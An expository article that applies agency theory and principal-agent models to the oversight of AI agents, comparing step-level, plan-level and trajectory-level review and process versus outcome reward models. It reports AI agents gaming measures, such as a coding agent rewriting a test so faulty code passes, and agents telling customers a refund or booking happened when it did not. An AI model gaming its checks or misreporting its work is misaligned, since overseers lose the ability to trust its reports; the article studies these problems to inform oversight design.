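# Behavior-Based and Outcome-Based Contracts as Models for Overseeing AI Agents

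## Paying for behavior or paying for results: the basic choice

Agency theory is the part of economics and management research that deals with delegation, where one party hands a task to another, cannot see everything the other does, and has to decide what to pay for. A standard example is a shop that hires a salesperson. The shop is the *principal*, the person or organization that delegates a task, and the salesperson is the *agent*, who carries it out. The shop could pay an hourly wage, which is a *behavior-based contract* because it rewards what the agent does, such as turning up, greeting customers and keeping the shelves in order, regardless of how much sells. Or it could pay a commission on each sale, which is an *outcome-based contract* because it rewards the agent's results. Anyone who gives work to an AI system has a similar choice between checking what the system does along the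 way and looking only at what it delivers.

The choice is hard because of *hidden action*, which is anything the agent does that the principal cannot see. An owner in the back office does not know whether the salesperson is helping a customer or reading the news. If the pay is the same either way, the salesperson may slacken, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a review of the field for management scholars, gives the example of a research scientist who pursues a private project on company time because the work is too complex for management to detect it.

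### What each contract costs

With a commission, the owner doesn't have to watch the salesperson. But sales also depend on the weather, competitors and the economy, so a good or bad month may not reflect how hard the salesperson worked. *Outcome uncertainty* is the degree to which results depend on things the agent does not control, and under a commission the agent bears the risk it creates.

Most people dislike uncertain pay. *Risk aversion* means preferring a certain payoff to a gamble with the same average, such as a guaranteed $3,000 a month over even odds of $2,000 or $4,000. A risk-averse salesperson will take the commission job only if the shop pays more on average than it would for a fixed salary. Eisenhardt's basic model assumes that the agent is more risk-averse than the employer, since a worker usually has one job while an employer can spread its investments.

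If the shop can see what the salesperson does, it should pay for behavior, because a commission would shift risk to the salesperson for no gain. If it can't, it can either buy the missing information, through a floor manager or a reporting system, and pay for behavior, or pay for results and accept the cost of the risk. The owner therefore compares the cost of measuring behavior with the combined cost of measuring outcomes and shifting risk to the salesperson. Eisenhardt calls this trade-off the heart of the theory, and the formal models behind it express the cost of the risk algebraically.

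Eight conditions affect whether a principal should pay for behavior or for results, and two of them describe the task. *Task programmability* is the degree to which the principal can specify the right behavior in advance. It is high for a cashier and low for the founder of a technology company. *Outcome measurability* is how cheaply, quickly and accurately the principal can judge the result.

| As this rises | the theory favors paying for | because |
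|---|---|---|
| Information systems | behavior | the principal can see what the agent does |
| Outcome uncertainty | behavior | shifting risk to the agent costs more |
| Agent's risk aversion | behavior | the agent demands more pay for bearing risk |
| Principal's risk aversion | outcomes | the principal wants to pass the risk on |
| Goal conflict | outcomes | the agent needs a reason to do what the principal wants |
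| Task programmability | behavior | right and wrong conduct are easier to tell apart |
| Outcome measurability | outcomes | the principal has something reliable to pay for |
| Length of the relationship | behavior | the principal learns to read the agent's conduct |

The goal-conflict row links greater conflict to paying for results. Eisenhardt reasons that an agent who wants what the principal wants will do the right thing without monitoring or a bonus, so a commission is unnecessary and a salary avoids its risk. When their goals conflict, the agent needs a motive, and paying for results supplies one. But conflict also gives the principal more reason to gather information about the agent, and good information favors paying for behavior, so distrust alone doesn't settle which contract to use.

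The rows also interact in another way. Eisenhardt (1985) pointed out in *Control* that if the agent does not mind risk, or if outside factors hardly affect results, risk no longer matters to the choice, and the principal need only ask whether behavior or results cost less to measure. Real contracts fall between the two extremes. A senior manager may have a salary, stock options and the hope of promotion, each with its own time frame.

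### When the principal can measure neither

Ten years before Eisenhardt's review, Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, examined the same problem within a parts distribution company. Its purchasing department had a staff of 22 and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while its warehouse employed about 1,400 people. The purchasers sent a description of each part to three or four manufacturers and compared the bids. They mostly did not need to know how anyone made the part. The warehouse foreman had to walk the floor, watch the workers pick and pack, ask why one of them was doing a job a certain way, and check each person's output record at the end of the day. Ouchi attributes the difference in headcount to the efficiency of prices over supervision. The case illustrates the cost of supervision but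 does not measure it, because some of the difference must reflect the labor of moving boxes, and managers made up a slightly larger share of the purchasing staff than of the warehouse staff.

Ouchi then asks whether an organization understands how the work produces the result and whether it can measure the result.

| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Results easy to measure** | Behavior or results (Apollo moon program) | Results (women's fashion boutique) |
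| **Results hard to measure** | Behavior (tin can plant) | Shared values (research laboratory) |

In the tin can plant, a supervisor who sees every worker and machine follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write down the right steps for a fashion buyer, but the shop can measure how fast each buyer's stock sells, how much the leftover dresses are marked down, and what margin remains. Eisenhardt later renamed the "process" axis "task programmability" and tested the combined theory on the pay of salespeople in 54 stores. She also noted that Ouchi's framework leaves out uncertainty, and therefore the question of who bears the risk.

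In the Apollo cell, both behavior and results could be measured. Engineers could specify every step of the flight, and it would be clear whether the capsule had returned. Ouchi says the program would choose behavior control, with hundreds of ground controllers following each step, because even one failure would be unacceptable. Measuring the result, however accurately, would reveal a failure only after the loss.

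This seems to conflict with Eisenhardt's table, in which a principal who fears risk moves *toward* paying for results. Her example is a young firm that buys a component from a supplier instead of making it, so that the supplier carries the risk. The two are consistent because paying for results protects the principal only when the agent can take on the loss. A supplier can absorb the loss from a bad batch of components, but no contractor can make up for the loss of a crew. Economists use the term *limited liability* for a limit on how much the agent can be made to lose when results are bad. The principal bears any loss beyond that limit, whatever the contract says.

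The last case is the research laboratory, where management cannot write rules that lead to a discovery, and the value of a discovery may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to show. Ouchi's answer is clan control, in which the laboratory recruits people whose long schooling has already taught them to want the right things, and maintains those values through seminars, professional meetings and publication. Hospitals do much the same with doctors and nurses. Eisenhardt treats this as the case of low goal conflict, where neither behavior nor outcomes need to be monitored. Ouchi acknowledges that a clan copes badly with turnover and that, because its evaluation is slow and subtle, it can drift far off course before anyone corrects it. In his summary, people who cooperate must either trust each other or monitor each other closely. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to a clan's schooling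 is the training meant to give a model its values.

### Steps, plans and trajectories

An AI agent, in the current sense, is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many turns, adapting to what it observes. A *step* is one action, such as running a command or sending a message. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps on a task, together with its result. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) writes the sequence as τ = (u, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, o_T, a_T), where u is the instruction, each a is an action and each o is an observation of the environment. At the end, the environment returns a reward r between 0 and 1 for how much of the task the agent completed.

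What an agent reports can differ from what it has achieved. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A person can review an agent's work at several points. Under *step-level approval*, a reviewer accepts or refuses each action before it runs. Under *plan approval*, the reviewer accepts or refuses the plan before work starts, and under *trajectory-level approval*, the reviewer accepts or refuses the whole piece of work after it is done. Developers face a related choice in training. They can grade intermediate steps, which is called *process feedback*, or only the final result, which is called *outcome feedback*. Either kind of feedback can lead to *reward hacking*, which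 is scoring well on the measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A salesperson on commission does this by pushing goods on customers who will later return them, and a coding agent does it by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes.

### How much to judge, and what to judge

Overseeing an agent involves two separate choices. The overseer decides whether to judge single steps or the whole trajectory, and whether to judge the agent's conduct or its result. Step-by-step checking therefore doesn't correspond directly to the salesperson's hourly wage, nor does a final check correspond directly to the commission.

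Writing on AI often merges judging behavior with judging results. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), for example, sorts reward models (models that score another model's work) by "input granularity", or how much of a response each score covers. An outcome reward model scores the whole response, and a process reward model scores each reasoning step. But according to the paper, a whole-response score may represent either a correct final answer or a human preference between complete answers, and a person stating that preference may care a good deal about how the model reached its answer.

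A single step can be scored entirely by the results that follow it. Xi and colleagues argue that an agent's actions often have no clear-cut correctness. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can press "back" with almost no harm done, and one that leaves the page where it should post a comment may seem to be moving away from its goal when it has to log in elsewhere first. So they rate each action by Q(s, a) = E[r], the expected final reward once the agent has taken action a in situation s. They also train the scorer on how much that expectation changes from one step to the next, so a step that raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 percent gets credit for the difference. If the final reward depends only on completion, skipping an identity check doesn't lower the agent's score as long as the task still goes through.

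*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this is from judging conduct. It compares ways of labeling steps in mathematical solutions. In the common automated method, a model writes eight continuations from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. But a model can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, so some wrong steps are labeled correct. On a test of finding the first error in a solution, a scorer trained on such labels averaged 40.1 out of 100. One trained on less than a third as many samples, with humans judging each step directly, averaged 56.5. At picking the best of eight finished answers, the scorer trained on automated labels did slightly better, 65.9 against 64.9, though a gap that small may mean little. Both scorers grade steps, but they are good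 at different things because one learned from results and the other from conduct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in a footnote that the literature uses "process reward model" for both.

The reverse combination, judging a whole trajectory for its conduct, is just as feasible. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran agents built on three models from 2025 through simulated airline and retail customer service, then had a language model check each complete run against the company's policy. The checks included whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it truthfully, reported data it had actually seen, and had done what it told the customer it had done. Between 27 and 78 percent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes failed these checks. The exact figures call for some caution because the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models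 under test, and a manual reading of 131 cases found faults in the benchmark itself. Still, some of this misconduct is visible only in the full run. For example, a message saying that a refund has gone through looks fine by itself, but the full record may show that the agent never issued one.

A single review can also check both behavior and results. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent that checks the result (ticket resolved, refund processed) and the conduct (identity verified, refund within a limit). In the same guide, Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee, and advises that grading what the agent produced is often better. In Eisenhardt's terms, the task is not programmable enough for a fixed script, even if a few of its rules can be specified in advance.

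Agency theory directly addresses only whether to judge behavior or results. Eisenhardt's eight conditions don't determine whether the shop should assess its salesperson customer by customer or once a quarter, and either schedule is compatible with a wage or a commission. For AI agents, however, the timing of a review limits what the reviewer can judge. A reviewer who approves a step or a plan in advance can judge only the proposed conduct and a guess about where it will lead. Once the work is done, the reviewer can judge the result, the conduct, or both.

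## The formal model: what observing an agent's actions is worth

A shop that hires a floor manager to watch its salesperson needs to know what the watching is worth. Economists work this out with the hidden-action model, comparing the best contract the shop can write when it sees only sales with the best one it could write if it also saw effort. In the simplest version, the agent (here, the salesperson) receives a fixed sum plus a constant share of output. Holmström, who helped develop the model, derives the general form of the model in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also derives it in *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to the same prize.

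### The contract and the agent's response

Output x is the agent's effort e plus noise ε:

x = e + ε

The noise averages zero and has variance v, which measures outcome uncertainty. Effort costs the agent e²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. Pay is f + bx, where f is a fixed sum and b is the agent's share of output x. A pure salary has b = 0, and an agent with b = 1 keeps every extra dollar of output.

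Under this contract the agent's pay has variance b²v. The model discounts the pay for risk by ½r times that variance, where r is the agent's risk aversion. (The discount is exact if the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the agent has what economists call exponential utility.) The contract is therefore worth this much to the agent:

f + be − e²/2 − ½rb²v

One more unit of effort earns the agent b and costs it e, so it works until e = b. A salesperson on a 20 percent commission supplies effort of 0.2, and one on a fixed salary supplies none. Zero effort can mean the least a person can get away with.

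The principal keeps (1 − b)e − f on average. The agent will sign only if the contract is worth at least as much as its next best option, which the model can set at zero. Since the principal can lower f until the agent is only just willing to sign, the principal ends up with the whole joint surplus and wants it to be as large as possible. When the two payoffs are added, the payments cancel:

S = e − e²/2 − ½rb²v

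Substituting e = b gives S = b − ½(1 + rv)b². A small increase in b changes this by 1 − (1 + rv)b per unit, which falls to zero at the best share:

b = 1/(1 + rv), with surplus S = 1/(2(1 + rv))

Now suppose the principal can see effort. It can offer a fixed wage for an agreed level of effort and nothing for less, which Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, calls a forcing contract. The agent bears no risk, so the surplus is e − e²/2, which peaks at e = 1 with a value of 1/2. Autor (2003), in *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk*, a set of lecture notes, describes this as full insurance and full incentives at once. Observation is worth the difference between the two surpluses:

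1/2 − 1/(2(1 + rv)) = rv/(2(1 + rv))

| Risk aversion r | Noise v | Agent's share b | Fixed sum f | Surplus, effort hidden | Surplus, effort seen | Value of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0 | any | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Risk aversion and noise affect the value of observation only through their product, rv. Doubling either one therefore has the same effect, and if either is zero, observation is worth nothing. Eisenhardt's table lists them as two separate conditions.

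In the second row, only 0.08 of the 0.40 loss comes from the risk that the agent bears. The other 0.32 is the value of work that the agent no longer does, because effort has dropped from 1 to 0.2. When results are noisy, the principal cuts the commission, which protects the agent from most of the risk but also reduces effort.

### Why the figure is an upper limit

Observation may be worth less than rv/(2(1 + rv)) because inspectors cost money and miss things. The formula also compares observation with the best linear contract, and a nonlinear contract might perform better using the same sales figures.

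James Mirrlees found such a contract in 1975 for this kind of output. It pays a flat wage unless output falls below some very low cutoff, and then imposes a harsh penalty. It works because, when noise is normal, extremely low output is strong evidence of low effort. With v = 1, an output of −4 is about 11 times as likely from an agent who supplies effort of 0.5 as from one who supplies 1, and an output of −10 is more than 200 times as likely. By lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty together, the principal can deter a lazy agent while almost never punishing a diligent one. The surplus gets as close to 1/2 as the principal likes, so observing the agent's actions would add almost nothing. The scheme requires unlimited penalties, and Holmström calls it extremely unrealistic.

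Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a better reason for linear pay in 1987. A real salesperson acts many times and watches the results come in. Under a monthly target, someone who has already reached it, or has no hope of reaching it, may hold back sales for next month. A constant commission rewards every sale equally whenever it comes, and under their assumptions it is the best contract of any shape. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, notes that economists often cite this result when they use linear contracts in one-shot models like the one above. Gabriel Carroll gave another reason in 2015. A linear contract gives the best guaranteed payoff to a principal who knows only some of the actions open to the agent.

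### When monitoring has value

*Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1979) examines when both parties could gain from making the agent's action visible, without assuming linear pay. In its model, output depends on the action and on a random state of the world, and the agent acts before learning the state. It finds that monitoring has potential value if and only if the principal cannot observe the state and the agent is risk-averse. In the linear model, these conditions are v > 0 and r > 0.

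The first condition matters because a principal who sees both the output and the state can work out the agent's action. A shop that knows exactly how many sales it lost to rain can add them back and infer the salesperson's effort.

As for the second, a risk-neutral agent can pay the principal a fixed sum c and keep the rest of the output, x − c. The agent then receives the full benefit of its effort and bears the full cost, so it chooses the effort that a principal who could observe it would have asked for. Autor describes the worker as renting the job from the firm, and the rent is the negative fixed sum in the last row of the table.

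Harris and Raviv prove that when both conditions hold, any contract based on output alone misses a trade that would benefit both sides. With r = 1 and v = 1, the agent gets half of output and supplies effort of 0.5. Raising effort to 0.6 would cost the agent 0.055 and earn it 0.05 in commission, a net loss of 0.005, while the principal would gain 0.05. Both would be better off if the principal paid the agent an extra 0.02 for the added effort, but the principal can't enforce that deal without seeing the effort.

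### An agent that cannot pay a fine

Renting the job to the agent works only if the agent can pay the rent even when output is low. Harris and Raviv's agent receives x − c, which is negative whenever output falls below c. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences therefore says this contract solves the problem only if a risk-neutral agent has "sufficient financial resources", which many agents lack. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) starts from a model in which the agent is risk-neutral but payments can never fall below zero. This is the strictest form of limited liability, and it can make observing the agent's actions valuable even when r = 0.

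Suppose effort costs the agent 3 and raises a task's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. A principal who sees effort pays 3 for it. One who sees only success or failure has to offer a bonus B large enough that working pays at least as well as slacking:

0.9B − 3 ≥ 0.6B, so B ≥ 3/0.3 = 10

The bonus is the cost of effort divided by the increase in the probability of success that effort brings, or 3 / 0.3 = 10. An agent who works receives the bonus with probability 0.9, so its expected pay is 9. If the principal could observe effort, it could pay the agent just 3 for working and save 6. Otherwise the agent keeps that 6, because it could expect to earn 0.6 × 10 = 6 without working, and the contract must make working at least as good for it.

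A fine for failure would remove the problem, provided the agent could pay it. If the agent received 4 for success and paid 6 for failure, working would earn it 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 on average, exactly the cost of effort, and slacking would earn it zero.

The cost of not observing effort depends heavily on how often a slacking agent succeeds. If a slacking agent never succeeded, a bonus of 3.33 would be enough, expected pay would be 3, and observing effort would save nothing. If a slacking agent succeeded 80 percent of the time, the bonus would have to be 30 and expected pay would be 27.

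So far the saving is a transfer from the agent to the principal, since the agent does the work in either case. But high bonuses can also prevent worthwhile work. Suppose success is worth 20 to the principal. Effort then adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 in expected value at a cost of 3, so it is worthwhile. A principal who can't observe effort would have to pay 9 to gain 6, and so does better to offer no bonus and accept a 60 percent success rate. In this example, worthwhile effort is lost in this way whenever success is worth between 10 and 30.

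### Which signals belong in the contract

Most principals have only partial information about what an agent does, such as a customer complaint, a time sheet or a glance across the shop floor. The standard result on such information is the informativeness principle, from Holmström's 1979 paper. A signal belongs in the contract if and only if it adds information about the agent's action beyond what output already provides.

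In symbols, let f(x, y; a) be the probability (or density) of seeing output x and signal y when the agent takes action a. The signal is worthless exactly when this splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

The action appears only in h, which does not contain y, so once the principal knows x, the probability of any particular y does not depend on the agent's action. Statisticians call x a sufficient statistic for a.

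Suppose a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes. The break-in is then evidence about the precautions, and the size of the loss adds nothing to it. If the insurer does not mind risk, the best insurance policy charges a fixed deductible for any break-in and covers the rest of the loss. Holmström also considers a repairman who maintains a machine. If an inspection shows that the machine failed because of a part outside the repairman's control, the contract should pay him more than if a part in his care had failed.

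As the repairman case suggests, a signal can help without showing the agent's conduct. In the linear model with r = 1 and v = 4, suppose three-quarters of the variance comes from the weather, which the shop can measure. Adjusting sales for the weather cuts the variance from 4 to 1 and raises the surplus from 0.10 to 0.25. This gain is more than a third of the gain from observing effort directly.

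The principle comes from the shape of the best contract. If the agent chooses between low effort L and high effort H, and the principal is risk-neutral and wants H, the best payment s(x) satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here u′ is how much the agent values one more dollar, λ and μ are positive constants, and f_L and f_H are the probabilities of output x under low and high effort. The left side rises with pay, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more. So the agent earns more for results that are more likely under high effort than under low effort. A second signal is useful only if it changes the ratio of f_L to f_H.

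Holmström finds this surprising because the principal in the model knows the agent's preferences and the contract, and so can predict the agent's effort exactly. But the principal still lacks a measure of effort to base pay on. Harris and Raviv suggest that this could explain why employers sometimes buy costly monitoring devices even when everyone already knows that a worker is shirking.

### How much a partial view is worth

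The 1979 paper draws a strong conclusion, that "even the most casual supervision" can benefit both sides. However noisy a signal is, the contract can give it a small enough weight that the extra risk is negligible next to the improvement in incentives. But the paper is explicit that the principle says nothing about how large the benefit is. The linear model can fill that in. Suppose a supervisor reports the agent's effort with an independent error of variance d, and pay depends on both output and the report. The best weighting makes the two measures work like a single one with variance vd/(v + d). With r = 1 and v = 4:

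| Error variance of the report | Surplus | Gain over output alone |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.103 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.178 |
| 0 (effort seen exactly) | 0.500 | 0.400 |

The contract should include the report with variance 100 if it is free, but almost any cost would outweigh its benefit. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb likewise find that the gains from a more precise signal fall toward zero as the agency problem weakens.

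A principal can also save money by checking less often. Holmström notes that a signal stays informative if the principal collects it only after a bad result, or only at random. If the check is exact and penalties can be high, even very rare checks are enough. Limited liability rules out high penalties, but a risk-neutral agent will respond just as well to a large reward. In the earlier example, the principal could check one job in ten, pay 30 if it finds that the agent worked, and pay nothing otherwise. Expected pay is 3, the same as with constant observation, but with a tenth of the inspections. Errors in the check make the scheme more expensive. If a lazy agent passes one check in five, the reward has to rise to 37.5 and expected pay to 3.75. A risk-averse agent would also want extra compensation for the uncertain pay.

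Harris and Raviv found that a contract using an imperfect check of this kind can take a simple form. It pays the agent on an agreed schedule if the monitor's reading is acceptable, and a lower fixed amount, as in dismissal, if it is not. In a special case they solve in full, more noise in the monitor (beyond a certain level) leads to more lenient standards, less effort and more dismissals, and the gain from monitoring shrinks toward zero. Holmström objected that their general results cover only monitors that have some chance of detecting any shirking. With severe enough penalties, such monitors work almost as well as observing the action itself, and he saw little reason to expect real ones to be that good.

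Holmström's informativeness principle has limits too. Researchers consider it the most robust result on moral hazard, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, but the 1979 proof assumes that the agent has a single best response to the contract, which Holmström conceded is hard to verify in general. The result can also fail if the principal may use only certain kinds of contract. Georgiadis cites 2001 work by Datar, Kulp and Lambert, who showed that ignoring some informative signals can be best under linear contracts.

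### What the algebra can and cannot establish

A derivation shows what follows from a set of assumptions, and it can correct intuitions about them. Holmström's proof shows that, within his model, even a very noisy signal can be useful, and the case r = 0 shows that watching an agent can be worth nothing. The algebra also shows which assumptions matter most. In the bonus example, observing the same risk-neutral agent is worth nothing to the principal if the agent can lose 6, but it is worth 6 if the agent can lose nothing.

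The figure of 0.40 depends on assuming r = 1 and v = 4, and researchers usually can't observe anyone's risk aversion. They can at most test whether noisier results go with weaker incentives, and even that is difficult if people who don't mind risk choose the riskier jobs. The model also doesn't show that real employers have found the best contract. Prendergast (1999), in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts.

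The value of 1/2 for observed effort also assumes that the principal knows the right amount of effort to demand, which in the forcing contract is e = 1. The model also gives the agent only one task, and more effort on it always raises output. If the agent has several tasks, or knows more than the principal about which action is best, observing the agent's actions may no longer be enough for the principal to know what to pay for.

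## Formal models in which the agent knows more or the measure misleads

Most jobs have several parts, some of which leave no record. Schools want teachers to teach spelling and arithmetic, which standardized tests measure, but also curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests mostly don't. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this case to explain why many employers pay a flat wage even though they have a good measure of output and workers who would respond strongly to a bonus. The basic risk model has difficulty explaining this practice.

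### Paying for the part that shows

Suppose a school pays teachers a bonus for test scores. If tested and untested skills compete for a teacher's time and energy, the bonus will lead the teacher to spend more on tested skills and less on untested ones. The school can't also pay for teaching untested skills, because it has no measure of that teaching, so the only way to reduce the shift through pay is to make the bonus smaller.

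Holmström and Milgrom derive the best bonus for this situation. With effort costs on the same scale as in the linear model, it is

b = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rv(1 − k²))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of tested and untested teaching is worth to the school, and k is how much untested teaching the teacher drops for each extra unit of tested teaching. As before, r is the teacher's risk aversion and v is the noise in the scores. The numerator is the value of a unit of tested teaching minus the value of what it displaces. If nothing is displaced (k = 0) and B₁ = 1, the formula turns back into the earlier 1/(1 + rv). With r = 1, v = 1 and B₁ = 1:

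| Untested teaching lost per unit of tested (k) | Value of untested teaching (B₂) | Best bonus share b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.29 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |

In the last row the two kinds of teaching help each other, so the school should pay a larger bonus than it would if the test covered the whole job. In the fourth row the best feasible bonus is zero. The calculated bonus is negative, which would mean fining the teacher for good scores, but any teacher could avoid the fine by lowering the scores without effort. In the third row the best bonus is zero for every value of v. Even a perfectly accurate test would not justify a bonus, because the problem is what the test leaves out.

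Holmström and Milgrom extend the argument with the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can easily check whether the work finished on time, but not how much care went into it. Suppose the contractor will work 40 hours for a flat fee before the work becomes a burden, and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between speed and care. The homeowner can then ask for a sensible mix. But even a small bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all the hours into speed. Because the model assumes the job is worthless without care, a flat fee is better than any bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

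This result depends on the 40 hours. In the linear model, an agent on a salary supplies no effort, so a contractor like that would do no work for a flat fee. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge assuming that people do some work without extra pay, and say this assumption matters much more with several tasks than with one. They also note that commercial building contracts often include bonuses or penalties for timing. They attribute this to commercial work being more standardized, which lets the buyer specify and check its quality, so the contractor can't trade quality for speed unnoticed.

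A principal can also protect unmeasured work by means other than pay. One is to forbid activities that compete with it. Holmström and Milgrom predict that an office will restrict personal business more tightly for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to get back to selling. Another is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak incentives.

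### When the measure and the goal diverge

A measure can also mislead when the agent has only one task. Steven Kerr described the general problem in the title of a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", and George Baker turned it into a formal model in 1992. In Baker's model, which Autor sets out in the same lecture notes, the principal can't base the contract on what it values and has to use a substitute measure. The effect of effort on that measure and its effect on the real value both vary with circumstances. The agent, but not the principal, sees the circumstances before the agent decides how hard to work.

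Autor gives an example with two equally likely situations. In one, a unit of effort adds 10 to the principal's value but only 5 to the measure. In the other it adds 5 to the value and 10 to the measure. On average the measure looks perfect, since effort adds 7.5 to each. But the agent works hardest exactly when its work matters least. If V and P are what a unit of effort adds to the value and to the measure, the best piece rate is

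b = E[VP] / E[P²] = 50/62.5 = 0.8

Suppose effort e costs the agent e²/2, as in the linear model. At a rate of 0.8, the agent supplies effort of 4 when effort is worth 10 and effort of 8 when it is worth 5, which gives an average surplus of 20. The ideal efforts would be 10 and 5, with an average surplus of 31.25. Raising the rate to 1 would lower the average surplus to 18.75, because most of the added effort would come when effort is worth only 5.

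The agent in this example is risk-neutral. In the linear model, a risk-neutral agent should keep every extra dollar of output, but Baker's principal still has reason to weaken the incentive. Some pay for results can be worthwhile even when the measure is bad. Here the measure and the value are perfectly negatively correlated across the two situations, but the best rate is still 0.8 because the agent needs some reason to work.

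Some agents go beyond misallocating effort and tamper with the measure, as AI systems do in reward hacking. Holmström and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test of basic skills in order to improve her own rating.

### When only the agent knows what to do

The models so far assume that the principal knows which actions it wants from the agent, even if it can't observe them. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, drops that assumption. The paper's example is a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. Headquarters knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions there, checks that the manager carries them out, and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it doesn't know whom to hire, what to build first or which suppliers to trust, so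 it couldn't tell whether the manager was doing the right things even by watching. It therefore leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to the project's profit.

Profit also depends more on luck in Armenia, so the risk model predicts a salary there. Prendergast wanted to explain why studies of real contracts so often fail to find that pattern.

In Prendergast's model, the agent works on one of several tasks. Output is the payoff of the chosen task plus the agent's effort. The agent knows the payoff of every task, while the principal knows only their average and standard deviation σ. The agent slightly prefers one task for private reasons. If the principal pays for effort, the agent works hard on its favorite task, which may have a low payoff. If the principal pays for output, the agent picks the task with the highest payoff.

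When there are two tasks and their payoffs follow the same normal distribution, the better one beats the average by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Let m be the extra cost of measuring output instead of effort. Leaving aside a small term for the agent's private preference, paying for output is better when

0.56σ > m

If m = 2, the standard deviation has to exceed about 3.5. With three tasks to choose from, the best one beats the average by about 0.85σ, and the threshold falls to about 2.4. More options make it harder for the principal to guess well, so Prendergast predicts more outcome pay in complex jobs. Holmström and Milgrom's argument implies less of it, because a complex job usually has more parts that nobody can measure. Prendergast's prediction requires an overall measure of performance, such as a store's profit.

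The principal also has options between giving orders and giving full discretion. When some tasks look better than others in advance and uncertainty is moderate, it can be best to rule out the least promising task, let the agent choose among the rest, and pay for effort. Alternatively, the agent can propose tasks. In one version, it proposes its own favorite and the one that is best for the principal, leaving out any task that neither would want. The principal can't tell the two proposals apart, so it picks one at random. This makes paying for effort attractive at higher levels of uncertainty than it would otherwise be, though paying for outcomes is still better when uncertainty is high enough. Paying for effort also becomes attractive at higher uncertainty when the agent's favorite task tends to be the principal's best one, which fits Eisenhardt's view that an agent who shares the principal's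 goals has less need of a commission.

Prendergast assumes that measuring output costs more than measuring effort, but Autor remarks that this varies with the setting. If output were cheaper to measure, the principal in this model would have little reason to pay for effort at any level of uncertainty.

The other assumption is that the output measure does not get worse as uncertainty rises. Prendergast considers a surgeon who is paid according to patients' death rates and can improve the figures by turning away risky patients. Colleagues would notice this with appendectomies, because they know what a normal case looks like, but they have no such standard for experimental surgery. Likewise, an Armenian manager may find it easier than a Canadian one to make a failing project look healthy in the accounts. If the measure deteriorates quickly enough, the relationship can reverse, so that more uncertainty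 favors paying for effort. In Prendergast's algebra this reversal holds only over a range of σ, because a distorted measure can at most destroy the value of the agent's effort, which is fixed, while the gain from choosing the right task keeps growing with σ.

### Noise in results and ignorance of the right action

A small example separates the two effects of uncertainty. A job can be done by two methods, each equally likely to be the right one. The right method yields 10 and the wrong one yields 0. A principal who prescribes a method and pays a salary for using it gets 5 on average. If the principal instead leaves the choice to an agent who can find out which method is right, the job yields 10. Learning and bearing risk together cost 3, which leaves 7, so delegation is better in this case.

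If the principal has done this kind of job before and picks the right method 90 percent of the time, prescription yields 9 and is the better choice. The two approaches yield the same amount when the principal is right 70 percent of the time.

The cost of 3 has two parts. Say that learning costs the agent 1. If the agent's pay includes a fifth of the output, it expects 2 from learning and 1 from guessing, so the difference just covers the cost of learning. The remaining 2 is compensation for risk. In the linear model this is ½rb²v, which comes to 2 when r = 1, b = 0.2 and luck adds a variance of 100 to the output. Tripling that variance raises the risk cost to 6:

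| Principal picks the right method | Variance from luck | Prescribe and pay for behavior | Delegate and pay for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5 | **7** |
| 50% | 300 | **5** | 3 |
| 90% | 100 | **9** | 7 |
| 90% | 300 | **9** | 3 |

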